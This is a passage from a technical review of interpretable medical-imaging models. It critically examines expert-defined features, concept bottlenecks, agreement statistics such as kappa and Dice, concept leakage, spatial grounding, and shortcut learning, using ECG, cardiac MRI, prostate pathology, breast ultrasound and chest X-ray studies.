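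Such features are only partly expert-defined. Clinicians coined the words, but an expert definition also sets which findings are relevant to a diagnosis and what must be visible for a finding to count as present. In the label-free breast model and *MedConcept*, a language model or a similarity score determines both. In ACT with its restriction, clinicians chose the evidence, but whether a finding is present depends on an image-text model's scores, which are more reliable for some findings than others. The scores for lung consolidation rose with the volume of consolidation that experts had outlined (a correlation of 0.58), but for lung nodules the correlation was only 0.17. A radiologist would therefore have reason to trust ACT's "consolidation" label more than its "nodule" label.

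### The price in accuracy and annotation

The comparisons with unconstrained networks, put side by side, do not support a general claim that expert features make diagnosis less accurate.

| Task and source | Does the diagnosis use only the named features? | Feature-based model | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis, Koh and colleagues | Yes | error 0.418 | error 0.441 |
| Lung nodules, Shen and colleagues | No | AUC 0.856 | AUC 0.847 |
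| Lung nodules, Brocki and Chung | Yes, with 107 formula-based measurements | accuracy 0.897 | accuracy 0.891 |
| Mammograms, Barnett and colleagues | Yes | AUC 0.84 | AUC 0.87 |
| Breast ultrasound, bottleneck, Harmanani and colleagues | Yes | AUC 0.918 | AUC 0.935 |
| Mammograms, bottleneck, Harmanani and colleagues | Yes | AUC 0.818 | AUC 0.824 |
| Breast ultrasound, MedCBR, Harmanani and colleagues | No | AUC 0.942 | AUC 0.935 |

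Most of these gaps are small enough that a different split of the data could produce them. In the cleanest test, Harmanani and colleagues compared the same pretrained network with and without a bottleneck. The bottleneck lowered AUC by 1.7 percentage points on ultrasound and 0.6 on mammograms. The choice of encoder mattered more, since an older bottleneck model without the strong pretraining reached only 0.848 on ultrasound, seven points below the newer one. On bird photographs, the same kind of bottleneck cut accuracy from 85.7% to 67.0%. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much of the information needed for the answer the named features capture, and radiologists have had decades to refine the list for breast imaging. MedCBR recovers the loss and a little more, but by letting the diagnosis bypass the features.

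Labelling the features takes a lot of expert time. For the ultrasound study, a radiologist judged 15 features for each lesion, which comes to about 16,000 judgements if each of the 1,064 patients had one lesion. Harmanani and colleagues name this dependence on annotation as a main limitation. The lung-nodule dataset needed up to four radiologists per scan, and some of their annotations were still too inconsistent for Shen and colleagues to use. Barnett and colleagues had only 30 images marked in detail but still needed a specialist to label the shape and margin of every mass.

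Koh and colleagues argue that feature labels can pay for themselves when images are scarce, since asking a doctor for a few more ratings on a scan may cost less than recruiting another patient. For a simplified case in which all relationships are linear and the training set is very large, they derive a bound on the benefit:

(excess error of bottleneck) / (excess error of standard model) ≤ [ (k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C² ] / [ σ_Y² + σ_C² ]

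Excess error is the avoidable part of a model's error, k is the number of expert features, d is the number of input values, σ_Y² is the amount of noise in the diagnoses, and σ_C² is the amount of noise in the feature labels. With 10 features, 1,000 inputs, and feature labels a tenth as noisy as the diagnoses, the bottleneck model's excess error is at most 10% of the standard model's. If the feature labels are as noisy as the diagnoses, the bound rises to about 50%. Real networks are not linear, so these numbers are only a guide, but a developer with a fixed budget should probably pay for a few features that clinicians agree on before a long list that they don't.

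Mining features from radiologists' existing reports avoids the expense of labelling images. Wu and colleagues still needed clinicians to specify what counted as evidence, but only once per diagnosis rather than once per image. For CT scans, this was enough to remove calcified arteries from the model's explanation for a diagnosis of depression.

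## Agreement with experts, and what it proves

Developers who build expert features into diagnostic systems usually support them with an agreement score. Some scores compare a network's diagnoses with clinicians' diagnoses, some compare the network's diagnoses with those its displayed features imply, and some compare one clinician's labels with another's. These scores measure different things but are easy to confuse. Barmak and colleagues, who wrote the three rules for premature ventricular contractions, reported high scores of the first two kinds, but neither kind shows that their network used the rules.

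### From embedding to expert features

Barmak and colleagues apply their method to a trained network without changing it. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, used the method to translate a deep network into a simpler machine-learning model. Often no simpler model exists for the same task, so Barmak and colleagues use a table of expert-defined features instead.

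They run m training cases through the network and write the embeddings as the rows of a matrix A, which has one column for each of the k numbers in an embedding. A second matrix, B, has the same cases as rows and l expert features as columns. The transition matrix T has k rows and l columns and should convert the first matrix into the second:

AT ≈ B

If A were square and invertible, T would simply be A⁻¹B. In practice A is rarely square, so Barmak and colleagues use a generalised inverse, the pseudo-inverse A⁺:

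T = A⁺B

They calculate A⁺ by singular value decomposition, which factors A into UΣVᵀ. U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and Σ has scaling factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To get A⁺ = VΣ⁺Uᵀ, they undo the rotations and replace every non-zero scaling factor with its reciprocal. The resulting T minimizes the total squared difference between AT and B.

For example, three heartbeats could have the two-number embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The P wave is absent only in the first beat, so B = (1, 0, 0). The formula gives T = (2/3, −1/3), so each estimate is two-thirds of the first number minus a third of the second. The estimates for the three beats are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. No choice of T would produce exactly 1, 0 and 0, but with a cutoff of 0.5 all three answers are right. A new beat with the embedding (1, 0.2) gets an estimate of 0.6, so the display would show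 "P wave absent".

The result then depends on what goes into B. In the published procedure, a panel of cardiologists and imaging specialists picks features that clinicians use in diagnosis and can measure consistently. The features must not duplicate one another, and the whole panel must accept them. For each feature, the panel also sets the range of values that goes with each diagnosis, so that a program can turn estimated features back into a diagnosis. Several experts then measure the same samples independently to see whether their values match, but Barmak and colleagues give no results for this check. Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues report the same kappas in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 workshop version of the study, but describe a procedure with one expert and no such check.

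For the ECG task, B needed values for 52,180 heartbeats, too many for cardiologists to fill in by hand. The signal-processing toolkit NeuroKit2 searched for P waves and measured the intervals between beats. A small neural network, trained for the purpose, assessed whether the QRS complex was wide and misshapen.

For the second task, heart disease on MRI scans, there were only 100 training patients, and cardiologists supplied the values themselves. The 20 measurements include the volumes of both ventricles when full and after contraction, the mass of the heart muscle, the thickness of its wall, and various ratios. Barmak and colleagues tested one diagnosis, dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the left ventricle is enlarged and pumps weakly. Their rules look for a large left ventricle relative to body size, increased muscle mass and an ejection fraction below 45%. The ejection fraction is the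 share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (full volume − volume after contraction) / full volume

Some of the 20 measurements fit the panel's own criteria poorly. The ejection fraction duplicates information in the two volumes, and few cardiologists can have much intuition for "the standard deviation of the standard deviation" of wall thickness. Because the method estimates each feature separately, the duplicated information can also be inconsistent. A display could show a full volume of 200 millilitres, a volume after contraction of 140 millilitres and an ejection fraction of 40%, although those volumes imply 30%. A program that calculated the ejection fraction from the measured volumes would avoid this inconsistency.

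### What the kappas compare

| Cohen's kappa between | Premature ventricular contraction (ECG) | Dilated cardiomyopathy (MRI) |
|---|---|---|
| the network's labels and the experts' labels | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| the network's labels and labels derived from the estimated features | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Barmak and colleagues describe 0.89 and 0.80 in their abstract as agreement with expert annotations. But by their own account of the method, those figures belong in the second row, which does not use the experts' diagnoses. The two sets of labels being compared both come from the network's embedding, one through the network's final layer and the other through the transition matrix.

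An explanation should agree with the network even when the network is wrong, but this agreement is poor evidence that the features help clinicians catch mistakes. Estimated features can warn a cardiologist only when they don't fit the diagnosis beside them. If the two sets of labels matched perfectly, the display would show supporting findings for every diagnosis, right or wrong.

The published kappas limit how good those warnings can be. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 heartbeats are premature ventricular contractions and that both ECG kappas refer to that label alone. A kappa of 0.98 then means that the network mislabels two or three beats, while a kappa of 0.89 means that the features imply a different label from the network's for about 14. Even if those 14 included all the network's errors, at least 11 would be false alarms. The proportion of false alarms hardly depends on the assumed 70, because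 the share of mismatched labels equals (1 − κ)(1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and Pₑ is nearly the same in both comparisons. On the heart scans, up to about two-thirds of the mismatches could be network errors, which would make them a much better warning. Barmak and colleagues don't report how many were.

The heart-scan figures are also less certain than they look. Barmak and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.84 for the kappa of 0.80, but they had only 50 test patients. Suppose the network labels 10 of them as having dilated cardiomyopathy and the features indicate it in 9, with 8 patients in both groups. Kappa is then about 0.80. If the features indicated the disease in one fewer of those 8 patients, kappa would drop to 0.73, which is outside the interval. The real uncertainty must be much larger than reported, unless the calculation counted image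 slices or some other unit more numerous than patients.

### Readable information and used information

Suppose an embedding has two entries. The first, e₁, is high when a beat comes early, and the second, e₂, is high when the P wave is missing. The network's last step is

score = 5e₁ − 2

A transition matrix could recover the missing P wave perfectly from e₂, even though the score does not depend on e₂. Setting e₂ to zero would change the displayed finding but not the diagnosis. A successful readout therefore shows only that the embedding contains information about the feature. To show that the network used that information, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing it and checking whether the diagnosis changes. A failed readout does not show that the information is absent, because T can only compute weighted sums of the embedding's entries and the network may store the feature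 in a more complicated form.

The kappas in the second row of the table do not even establish that the information is present. Suppose an embedding has a single entry, which is 1 if the network labels the beat a premature ventricular contraction and 0 otherwise. For each feature, the formula for T gives the feature's average value among the training beats with that label. Suppose 95% of those beats lack a P wave, 98% have a wide QRS complex and 70% have a full compensatory pause. Every beat with the label then gets the estimates 0.95, 0.98 and 0.70, and every other beat gets three zeros. With a cutoff of 0.5, the display lists all three findings for every beat labeled a premature ventricular contraction and none for any other beat.

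Labels derived from these findings would match the network's labels exactly, for a kappa of 1. Yet the display would report a full compensatory pause for the 30% of premature contractions that don't have one. The findings would only restate the diagnosis in clinical language. (Leakage in bottleneck models is a related problem.)

The real embedding has 8,192 entries and presumably contains far more than the label, but a score that compares only diagnoses can't measure how much more. Comparing each estimated feature with its measured value would be more informative, preferably among beats with the same diagnosis, where the label can't distinguish one beat from another. Koh and colleagues compared individual features in their knee X-ray study, but Barmak and colleagues report only agreement between diagnoses.

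The heart scans raise a further problem, because each of the 100 training patients has an embedding of 1,024 numbers. If the 100 rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, some T will reproduce any B exactly on the training data, whatever B contains. In the three-heartbeat example, suppose each embedding had a third number, making the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Then T = (1, 0, −1) yields exactly 1, 0 and 0. If coin tosses had filled B with 0, 1 and 1 instead, T = (0, 1, 0) would fit those exactly.

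A perfect fit on the training patients would therefore mean nothing. Barmak and colleagues calculated their kappas on separate test patients, so this problem doesn't explain the 0.80. But it does mean that infinitely many matrices fit the training data equally well. The pseudo-inverse selects the one with the smallest entries (in the least-squares sense), a choice that is mathematically convenient but has no clinical meaning. The ECG task is safer in this respect because it has over six times as many beats as embedding entries.

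The QRS finding has a different weakness. Its values in B came from the small neural network, so for this feature the transition matrix maps one network's embedding to another network's output. Barmak and colleagues do not report the small network's accuracy. A cardiologist can still measure the width of the complex on the tracing, but can't find out why the small network classified its shape as abnormal.

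The programs that filled in B could run directly on each new tracing. NeuroKit2 finds P waves in the signal itself, without using the diagnostic network's embedding. If it finds one in a beat that the network has labelled a premature ventricular contraction, the P wave is independent evidence of a mistake, whereas an estimate taken from the embedding may repeat the mistake. Direct measurement therefore looks better for catching errors. The extra step of using the transition matrix would be justified if it helped the cardiologist understand the network's reasoning, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

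Later work by members of the group has moved towards direct measurement. In *Method for interpreting decisions made by deep learning models*, Slobodzian and Barmak (2024) cut the heart measurements to 15 and proposed taking them from an automatic outline of the heart's chambers and muscle. A physician would see volumes as numbers, ratios as pie charts and wall thickness on the 17-segment heart diagram that cardiologists already use. They point out that the measurements may confirm or refute the network's diagnosis, which is possible because the measurements do not come from that network's embedding.

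Chaban, Manziuk and colleagues went further and computed the diagnosis from such measurements in *Intelligent information system for knowledge integration into artificial intelligence models*, a paper presented at a workshop in December 2025. Their classifier receives the volume, surface area, roundness and position of each outlined part of the heart, along with a map of which parts are connected. It diagnosed 94.0% of cases correctly on the public dataset that Barmak and colleagues had used, compared with 89.1% for a plain network given handcrafted measurements. The original image network had scored just over 96.5%, so computing the diagnosis from measurements may have lowered accuracy by two or three points, though the tests may not be strictly comparable.

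None of these studies tested the output on clinicians. Barmak and colleagues define "understandable" as how well healthcare professionals can follow the model's decisions, then propose to assess it partly with Cohen's kappa. But a kappa between two sets of computer-generated labels doesn't measure whether a cardiologist can follow those decisions. Slobodzian and Barmak write that their charts can improve diagnostic accuracy but report no experiment to test this, and Chaban and colleagues leave clinical trials to future work. Radiuk and colleagues do warn that explanations could give clinicians a false sense of security.

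### When the experts disagree

People who disagree about whether a gland is "poorly formed" can't settle it by measuring again, as they could with QRS width. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem on a large scale in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. With 54 pathologists from ten countries, they built GleasonXAI, which marks regions of prostate tissue and attaches a description to each, such as "poorly formed glands" or "single cells". Every description belongs to one Gleason pattern, and the system derives the pattern from the descriptions alone. The displayed features therefore affect the result by design, whereas it is still unclear whether they do so for the transition matrix.

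The team began with a published description of what each Gleason pattern looks like, and nine specialists updated its wording to match current guidelines. The vocabulary has three levels. The top level is the patterns 3, 4 and 5, with higher numbers for more aggressive cancer. Below them are nine "explanations", and below those are finer "sub-explanations". Three pathologists independently outlined areas in each of 1,015 images of small tissue cores. They chose a sub-explanation for each area, or wrote their own description if none fitted.

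However, each pathologist saw an area that other pathologists had already assigned to a Gleason pattern, and had to explain that pattern. They could pick a description from another pattern if they disagreed, and sometimes did. Still, they were mostly justifying the assigned pattern, much as the language model in *DeepArrhythmia* justifies a label in its instructions. Their agreement about the patterns is therefore probably higher than it would have been if they had not seen the assigned pattern.

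Even so, agreement fell quickly as the descriptions became more specific. The table gives the share of tissue pixels on which the three pathologists agreed.

| Level of detail | All three agree | Two of three agree | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 61.3% | 36.2% | 2.5% |
| Explanation | 45.4% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Sub-explanation | 30.0% | 37.8% | 32.2% |

Some of this disagreement is about where a feature's borders lie. Where all three pathologists chose different explanations, one had usually marked the spot as benign tissue, while the other two mostly chose explanations from the same Gleason pattern. But the pathologists also disagreed about whether a feature appeared anywhere in an image. Mittmann and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more raters. "Individual glands" averaged 0.61 and "poorly formed glands" 0.50,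 while "compressed glands" reached only 0.18 and "single cells" 0.15. For comedonecrosis, an area of dead tissue within the tumour that matters in judging a patient's risk, kappa ranged from −0.05 in one group of three pathologists to 0.85 in another. A developer who recruited only one of those groups could have judged the feature either unusable or highly reliable.

Mittmann and colleagues used "soft labels" to handle conflicting labels. If two pathologists mark a pixel as "poorly formed glands" and the third marks it as "individual glands", the training target is two-thirds the first and one-third the second. The usual method, a majority vote, would have discarded the 13.6% of pixels with no majority, along with every minority opinion elsewhere. They also trained the system on the nine explanations rather than the sub-explanations, which were too inconsistent.

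To score the results, they used the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two marked regions overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of the first + area of the second)

Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 70 pixels have a Dice score of 0.70. GleasonXAI scored 0.713 for Gleason patterns on the test images, compared with 0.691 for a network that learned the patterns directly. The lead is small, and each figure is an average of only three training runs, but making the diagnosis depend on named features evidently did not lower the score here. Soft labels made a much bigger difference. Among networks that learned the explanations with the same standard training penalty, the average Dice score, with each Gleason pattern weighted equally, was 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with majority votes.

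The system's descriptions were less reliable than its Gleason patterns. Among the descriptions it predicted at all, accuracy ranged from 44.4% for "poorly formed glands" to 73.8% for "individual glands". It never ranked the rarest ones, including comedonecrosis (dead tissue within the tumour), as the most likely label. For over half of the comedonecrosis pixels, at least one pathologist had also chosen "solid groups of tumour cells", which belongs to the same pattern. Most of the system's confusions were also within a pattern. Such errors don't change the grade, but a pathologist could see a correct pattern 5 with the wrong description and no mention of the dead tissue.

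Disagreement among the experts also limits how high an agreement score can go, so a program's score for a feature means little unless the experts' agreement with each other is reported too. By the figures in the table, a program that always gave the most common label for a pixel would match a randomly chosen one of the three pathologists on 86% of pixels for Gleason patterns, 77% for explanations and 66% for sub-explanations. No program could do better on these images. A score of 75% on explanations would therefore be close to the maximum, whereas a program that got QRS width right 75% of the time would be a bad measuring instrument.

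A program that reached the limit would have learned how these pathologists use their vocabulary. That is useful because a pathologist reading the display will probably understand the words in the same way. But matching their usage does not make the descriptions correct in the way that a measured width is. To find out whether "poorly formed glands" identifies more dangerous cancers, researchers would need to compare the label with evidence that doesn't depend on the pathologists' judgement, such as patients' later outcomes.

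With soft labels, a system could give a more modest result, such as an estimate that about two in three pathologists would use a given description for a particular area. GleasonXAI's internal numbers are close to such an estimate, but its standard image colours each pixel by the most likely description only, which hides the descriptions that fewer pathologists would use. Mittmann and colleagues suggest displaying every description above a probability threshold. This could also be useful in dermatology, where specialists' explanations of the same lesion overlap only partly.

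It would also change when an expert's disagreement shows that the system is wrong. A cardiologist who finds a P wave where the display reads "P wave absent" has found a mistake, but a pathologist who rejects "poorly formed glands" may just be among the third of pathologists who would have chosen another term.

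## Computational tests of what the features encode

Researchers can test what a feature score contains, which agreement with experts can't settle, by changing an image, a training label or a feature score and recording how the rest of the model responds. These tests, which need no human readers, have shown that a score can contain information that its name doesn't describe, come from the wrong part of the image, fail to measure the named quantity, or depend on a spurious cue such as a hospital's scanner.

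### Leakage

Suppose a skin-lesion model displays "asymmetry: present" whenever its asymmetry score exceeds 0.5. During training, information about the diagnosis has leaked into this score, so that asymmetric melanomas score 0.95 and asymmetric moles score 0.75. The predictor has learned to call a lesion a melanoma when the score is above 0.85. A dermatologist who looks at one of each sees the same correct label for both, but the model calls one a melanoma and the other a mole.

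Displaying the score would not help much, because a dermatologist would probably read 0.95 as severe asymmetry or high confidence. Corrections also go wrong. If the dermatologist confirms that the mole is asymmetric, the software has to replace the score of 0.75 with a standard value for "present", usually the 95th percentile of the model's scores, which here would be 0.95. This would change the diagnosis from mole to melanoma even though the dermatologist agreed with the display.

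In 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reported leakage in models that graded arthritis on knee X-rays. Each model could use only one of the ten radiologist features. For comparison, another model predicted the grade from the radiologists' own value for the same feature. The table gives the typical error in grade units.

| Source of the feature value | One feature (range over the ten) | All ten features |
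|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |

The jointly trained models predicted the grade far more accurately from one feature than the true value of that feature allows. In the clearest case, the error was 0.44 with the model's value for the feature and 0.80 with the radiologists' value. Adding the other nine features lowered the model's error only to 0.42, so the unit named after that one finding must have encoded most of the network's information about the grade.

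Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that avoiding joint training does not prevent leakage. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to score two features, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Without leakage, it should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores also reflected how far each image was from the first network's boundary between yes and no, and some digits look more like a four than others do.

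An incomplete list of features makes leakage worse. In another experiment by the same team, a case was positive if at least two of three conditions held, but the model had named units for only two of them. A predictor given the true yes-or-no values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third condition.

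Clinical feature lists are often incomplete in this way. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using features such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the listed features. If the tissue contains hints of spread, the model can encode them in its "tumour grade" score. An oncologist who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's estimate of spread as well.

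Parisini and colleagues define this kind of leakage with mutual information. It is present when

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where c is the true feature, ĉ is the model's score for it and y is the diagnosis. If asymmetric melanomas and asymmetric moles are equally common, then among those lesions the word "asymmetric" gives no information about the diagnosis, while the score gives one bit, enough to settle it. A score can also reveal too much about the other features. Parisini and colleagues measured both kinds of leakage, and their measures predicted how models would respond to corrections better than earlier ones did. A related measure from Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, has so far had its main tests on synthetic data.

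By 2025, critics had moved from questioning training schemes to questioning the design itself. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that training rewards each unit for containing its feature but doesn't penalise it for containing more. At the extreme, one unit could encode the whole image and still predict its feature perfectly. In one of their tests, a model had to name the shape of a computer-generated object from other properties, such as its colour and size. Those properties give little information about shape, yet a standard bottleneck model scored 100%. When the team forced the units to contain only their named properties, accuracy fell to about 30%.

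### Remedies and their costs

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the asymmetry example, because both lesions would then send a 1 to the predictor. It would also discard legitimate information, such as whether the network gave an irregular border a probability of 51% or 99%. Parisini and colleagues treat models with 0/1 features and independent training as free of leakage by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features could capture a surprising amount about the data. The two positions are compatible if the number of features matters, since a single yes-or-no feature can hide very little, while 150 of them have more possible combinations than any dataset has patients.

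In independent training, the predictor learns from clinicians' labels instead of scores such as 0.95 and 0.75, so it can't learn to put a cutoff between them. On the knee X-rays, this kept the single-feature models close to the radiologists' values but slightly reduced accuracy when all ten features were available. Some leakage can remain if the finished system still feeds unrounded scores into the predictor. With a weight of 2 on asymmetry, for example, the melanoma would get 0.4 more points than the mole for the same finding.

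A developer can also add an unnamed channel to try to absorb the extra information, so that each named feature encodes only what its name describes. The drawback is that nobody can interpret the new channel. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this by adding a third, unlabelled unit in the experiment with three conditions. The unit did not reliably learn the missing condition, and the two named units still contained information about each other.

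Almudévar and colleagues propose an information penalty. For a yes-or-no feature, they set a fixed target for the unit's value, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalise the squared distance from it. Asymmetric melanomas and asymmetric moles would both be pulled towards 3. In information terms, the penalty pushes

I(z; x | c)

towards zero, where z is the unit's value, x the image and c the true feature. Once the true feature is known, the unit should reveal nothing more about the image.

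The penalty worked almost perfectly on computer-generated objects but much less well on photographs. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the units of a standard bottleneck removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about unlisted properties. The strongest penalty lowered this only to 17.6%, while classification accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy should not count against the method, because it shows how much of the original accuracy came from unlisted information. This is useful to a developer, who can look for the missing features and add them, but a hospital using the penalised model in the meantime would make more wrong diagnoses. None of these experiments used medical images.

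Feature accuracy, the standard check on a bottleneck, hardly reflected leakage. On the photographs, it was 84.8% both with no penalty and with the strongest one. On the computer-generated objects, every model had perfect feature accuracy, whether or not it leaked. A developer who reports only that a model recognises "asymmetry" 95% of the time has therefore not shown that the diagnosis depends on asymmetry.

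### Where in the image a feature comes from

A score can also depend on the wrong pixels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* examined bird models whose heatmaps for "leg colour" missed the leg and whose heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. The team suspected that the heatmap methods caused part of the mismatch.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed the images instead of using heatmaps. For each feature, they defined a local region, the smallest part of the image sufficient to determine it. They then altered only what lay outside that region, either by searching for the change that most affected the model's score for the feature or by blanking out the region of an unrelated feature. If the score for "red fruit" changes when only the bowl is removed, it depends partly on the bowl. They also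 compared scores across real images with the same true value for a feature. Many commonly used models failed these tests, even on data where the surroundings gave no useful clue to the feature.

*Beyond Classification* (2026) describes how a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network, can also base a correct diagnosis on an internal summary that has little connection with the lesion.

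In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026) used radiologists' outlines of lesions to train features to respond in the right place. They derived two zones from each outline. Features of shape, margin and internal echoes should respond within the lesion. Shadowing and enhancement should respond in a band just below it, because a lesion alters the sound waves that pass through it. The network produces a coarse 14 × 14 map for each of 16 features, and training penalises activity outside the feature's zone. A linear predictor computes the diagnosis from the 16 feature scores alone.

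The main measure of alignment is

share in zone = activity inside the zone / activity in the whole map

For the lesion features, this share was 14.9% in the ordinary bottleneck model and 81.5% in the model trained with outlines. The strongest point of the map fell inside the lesion 21.1% of the time in the ordinary model and 91.5% of the time in the model trained with outlines. For shadowing and enhancement, the share in the band rose from 9.9% to 58.5%. The AUC for diagnosis was 0.874 for a network without a bottleneck, 0.869 for the ordinary bottleneck model and 0.892 for the model trained with outlines. The average AUC for the features rose from 0.741 to 0.771.

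The improvement in alignment is far too large to be due to chance, but the improvement in diagnosis may be. Tonmoy and colleagues also trained the model on outlines they had deliberately shrunk. The AUC fell to 0.853 with the mildest shrinkage, which left the outlines almost unchanged (a Dice score of 0.94), but was 0.878 with much heavier shrinkage (a Dice score of 0.72). Damage to the outlines is unlikely to explain this pattern, so AUC differences of 0.02 or 0.03 probably reflect variation between training runs.

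The alignment figures should also be read with caution because they measure almost exactly what the training rewarded. "Spiculated margin" and "echo pattern" share a zone, so a unit meant to detect one could respond to the other and still get a perfect alignment score. Each cell in a network's map usually draws on a larger area of the image than the cell covers, so activity inside the lesion can depend on pixels outside it. Blanking out the surroundings, as Raman and colleagues did, would test for that dependence directly. Tonmoy and colleagues themselves warn that activity in the right zone doesn't establish that a feature has the right meaning.

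### Whether a "volume" is a volume

Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, studied a model that estimates the heart's ejection fraction from ultrasound videos. The model first produces two numbers, labelled as the volume of the left ventricle when full and after contraction. It then calculates the ejection fraction from these two numbers alone, as their difference divided by the first. A cardiologist would expect such a model to be completely transparent, since the formula is standard and both of its inputs are familiar measurements.

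However, the formula gives the same answer if both volumes are multiplied by the same number. A heart that holds 120 millilitres when full and 60 after contraction has an ejection fraction of 50%, and so does one that holds 1.8 and 0.9. If the training loss (the error that training minimises) depends only on the ejection fraction, it is the same for both pairs, so training may settle on any scale. Han and Kim trained one model with this loss and another with a loss that also penalised errors in the two volumes, measured in millilitres, and tested both on 1,276 new videos.

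| | Trained on ejection fraction only | Trained on volumes too |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ejection fraction (percentage points) | 6.89 | 7.30 |
| Error in full volume | 89.8 ml | 25.8 ml |
| Error in volume after contraction | 43.0 ml | 16.0 ml |
| Spread of predicted full volumes (true spread 45.7 ml) | 0.1 ml | 22.5 ml |
| Correlation with true full volume | −0.22 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with true volume after contraction | 0.63 | 0.66 |

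The first model estimated every patient's full volume at between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres, which no cardiologist would believe. The true average was 91.6. If a developer multiplied every volume by 50 to make the display look sensible, all patients would appear to have full volumes between 80 and 100 millilitres, including those with badly enlarged hearts. The ejection fractions would not change, so checking the diagnosis would not reveal the problem.

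Correlations with the true volumes would reveal only part of the problem. The correlation for the volume after contraction is nearly the same in both models, which is possible because correlation ignores units. The correlation for the full volume is much worse in the first model, although Han and Kim consider that figure unstable because the predictions hardly vary. Han and Kim had made the same mistake in an earlier version, where they added a penalty for errors in the ratio of the two volumes. That ratio is one minus the ejection fraction, so the penalty counted the same error twice, even though it looked like training on volumes.

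This fault is the opposite of leakage, because the layer contains less information than its label implies. It is less likely in a standard bottleneck, where developers train each feature against clinicians' labels. The remedy only partly worked, since the second model's volumes still had about half the true spread. It appeared to increase the error in ejection fraction by 0.4 points, but this is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Neither model was very accurate. An established video network had an error of 4.8 points on the same task, and always guessing the same value gave 9.1. But the algebra also holds for a better network. Han and Kim expect the same problem with other features that don't depend on size, such as the shape of a lesion, though they haven't tested this.

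### Shortcuts and changes of hospital

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital routines and imbalances between patient groups as common sources. If most pneumonia patients in the data come from one hospital, a network can learn to recognise that hospital's X-rays. Koh and colleagues suggested in 2020 that expert features might protect against such cues, because a bottleneck limited to features such as "ground-glass opacity" or "collapsed lung" has no unit for the hospital where an X-ray was taken.

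For *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) built ten sets of chest X-rays and skin photographs in which a cue matched the diagnosis perfectly during training. For example, all positive skin images might come from Vienna and all negative ones from Barcelona. In the final test they reversed the pairing, so a model that relied on the cue would be wrong nearly every time.

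Their own model, KnoBo, takes its features from medical literature. A search program retrieves passages from PubMed, textbooks or similar sources, and a language model turns them into about 150 questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Separate detectors, trained on other images with accompanying text, including 377,110 X-rays with radiologists' reports, answer the questions. A linear predictor combines the answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the cue as in training and then with the cue reversed. The hybrid uses KnoBo's features plus an unnamed channel.

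| Images and cue | Ordinary network | KnoBo | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, source dataset | 99.9 → 0.1 | 91.6 → 52.3 | 99.6 → 8.2 |
| X-rays, patient's age | 97.4 → 3.2 | 88.8 → 38.8 | 95.0 → 10.8 |
| Skin, hospital | 99.2 → 10.0 | 88.2 → 77.5 | 100.0 → 26.8 |
| X-rays, average of five cues | 96.7 → 17.0 | 89.7 → 58.8 | 95.2 → 30.6 |
| Skin, average of five cues | 95.6 → 47.6 | 86.0 → 70.5 | 92.2 → 52.0 |

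KnoBo was much more robust than the ordinary network, but not fully protected. With the source of the X-rays reversed, it performed at about chance. With age reversed, it performed below chance, so information about age was still reaching the diagnosis through the features. This is unsurprising because many chest X-ray findings are more common in older patients. The hybrid lost most of the protection because its unnamed channel could use the shortcut, which was the best predictor available in training.

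The bottleneck explains only part of KnoBo's result. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the same feature data but had it diagnose without a bottleneck. With the cues reversed, it averaged 55.1% on X-rays, against 58.8% for KnoBo and 17.0% for the ordinary network, so most of the gain on X-rays came from learning about clinical findings on other images. On skin photographs the bottleneck itself seems to have mattered more, since the version without it reached 59.1% and KnoBo 70.5%. Named features gave little protection when they came from the same data as the shortcut. Another bottleneck model, which chose its features from the misleading training data and scored them by image-text similarity, reached only 34.8% on X-rays and 51.4% on skin photographs.

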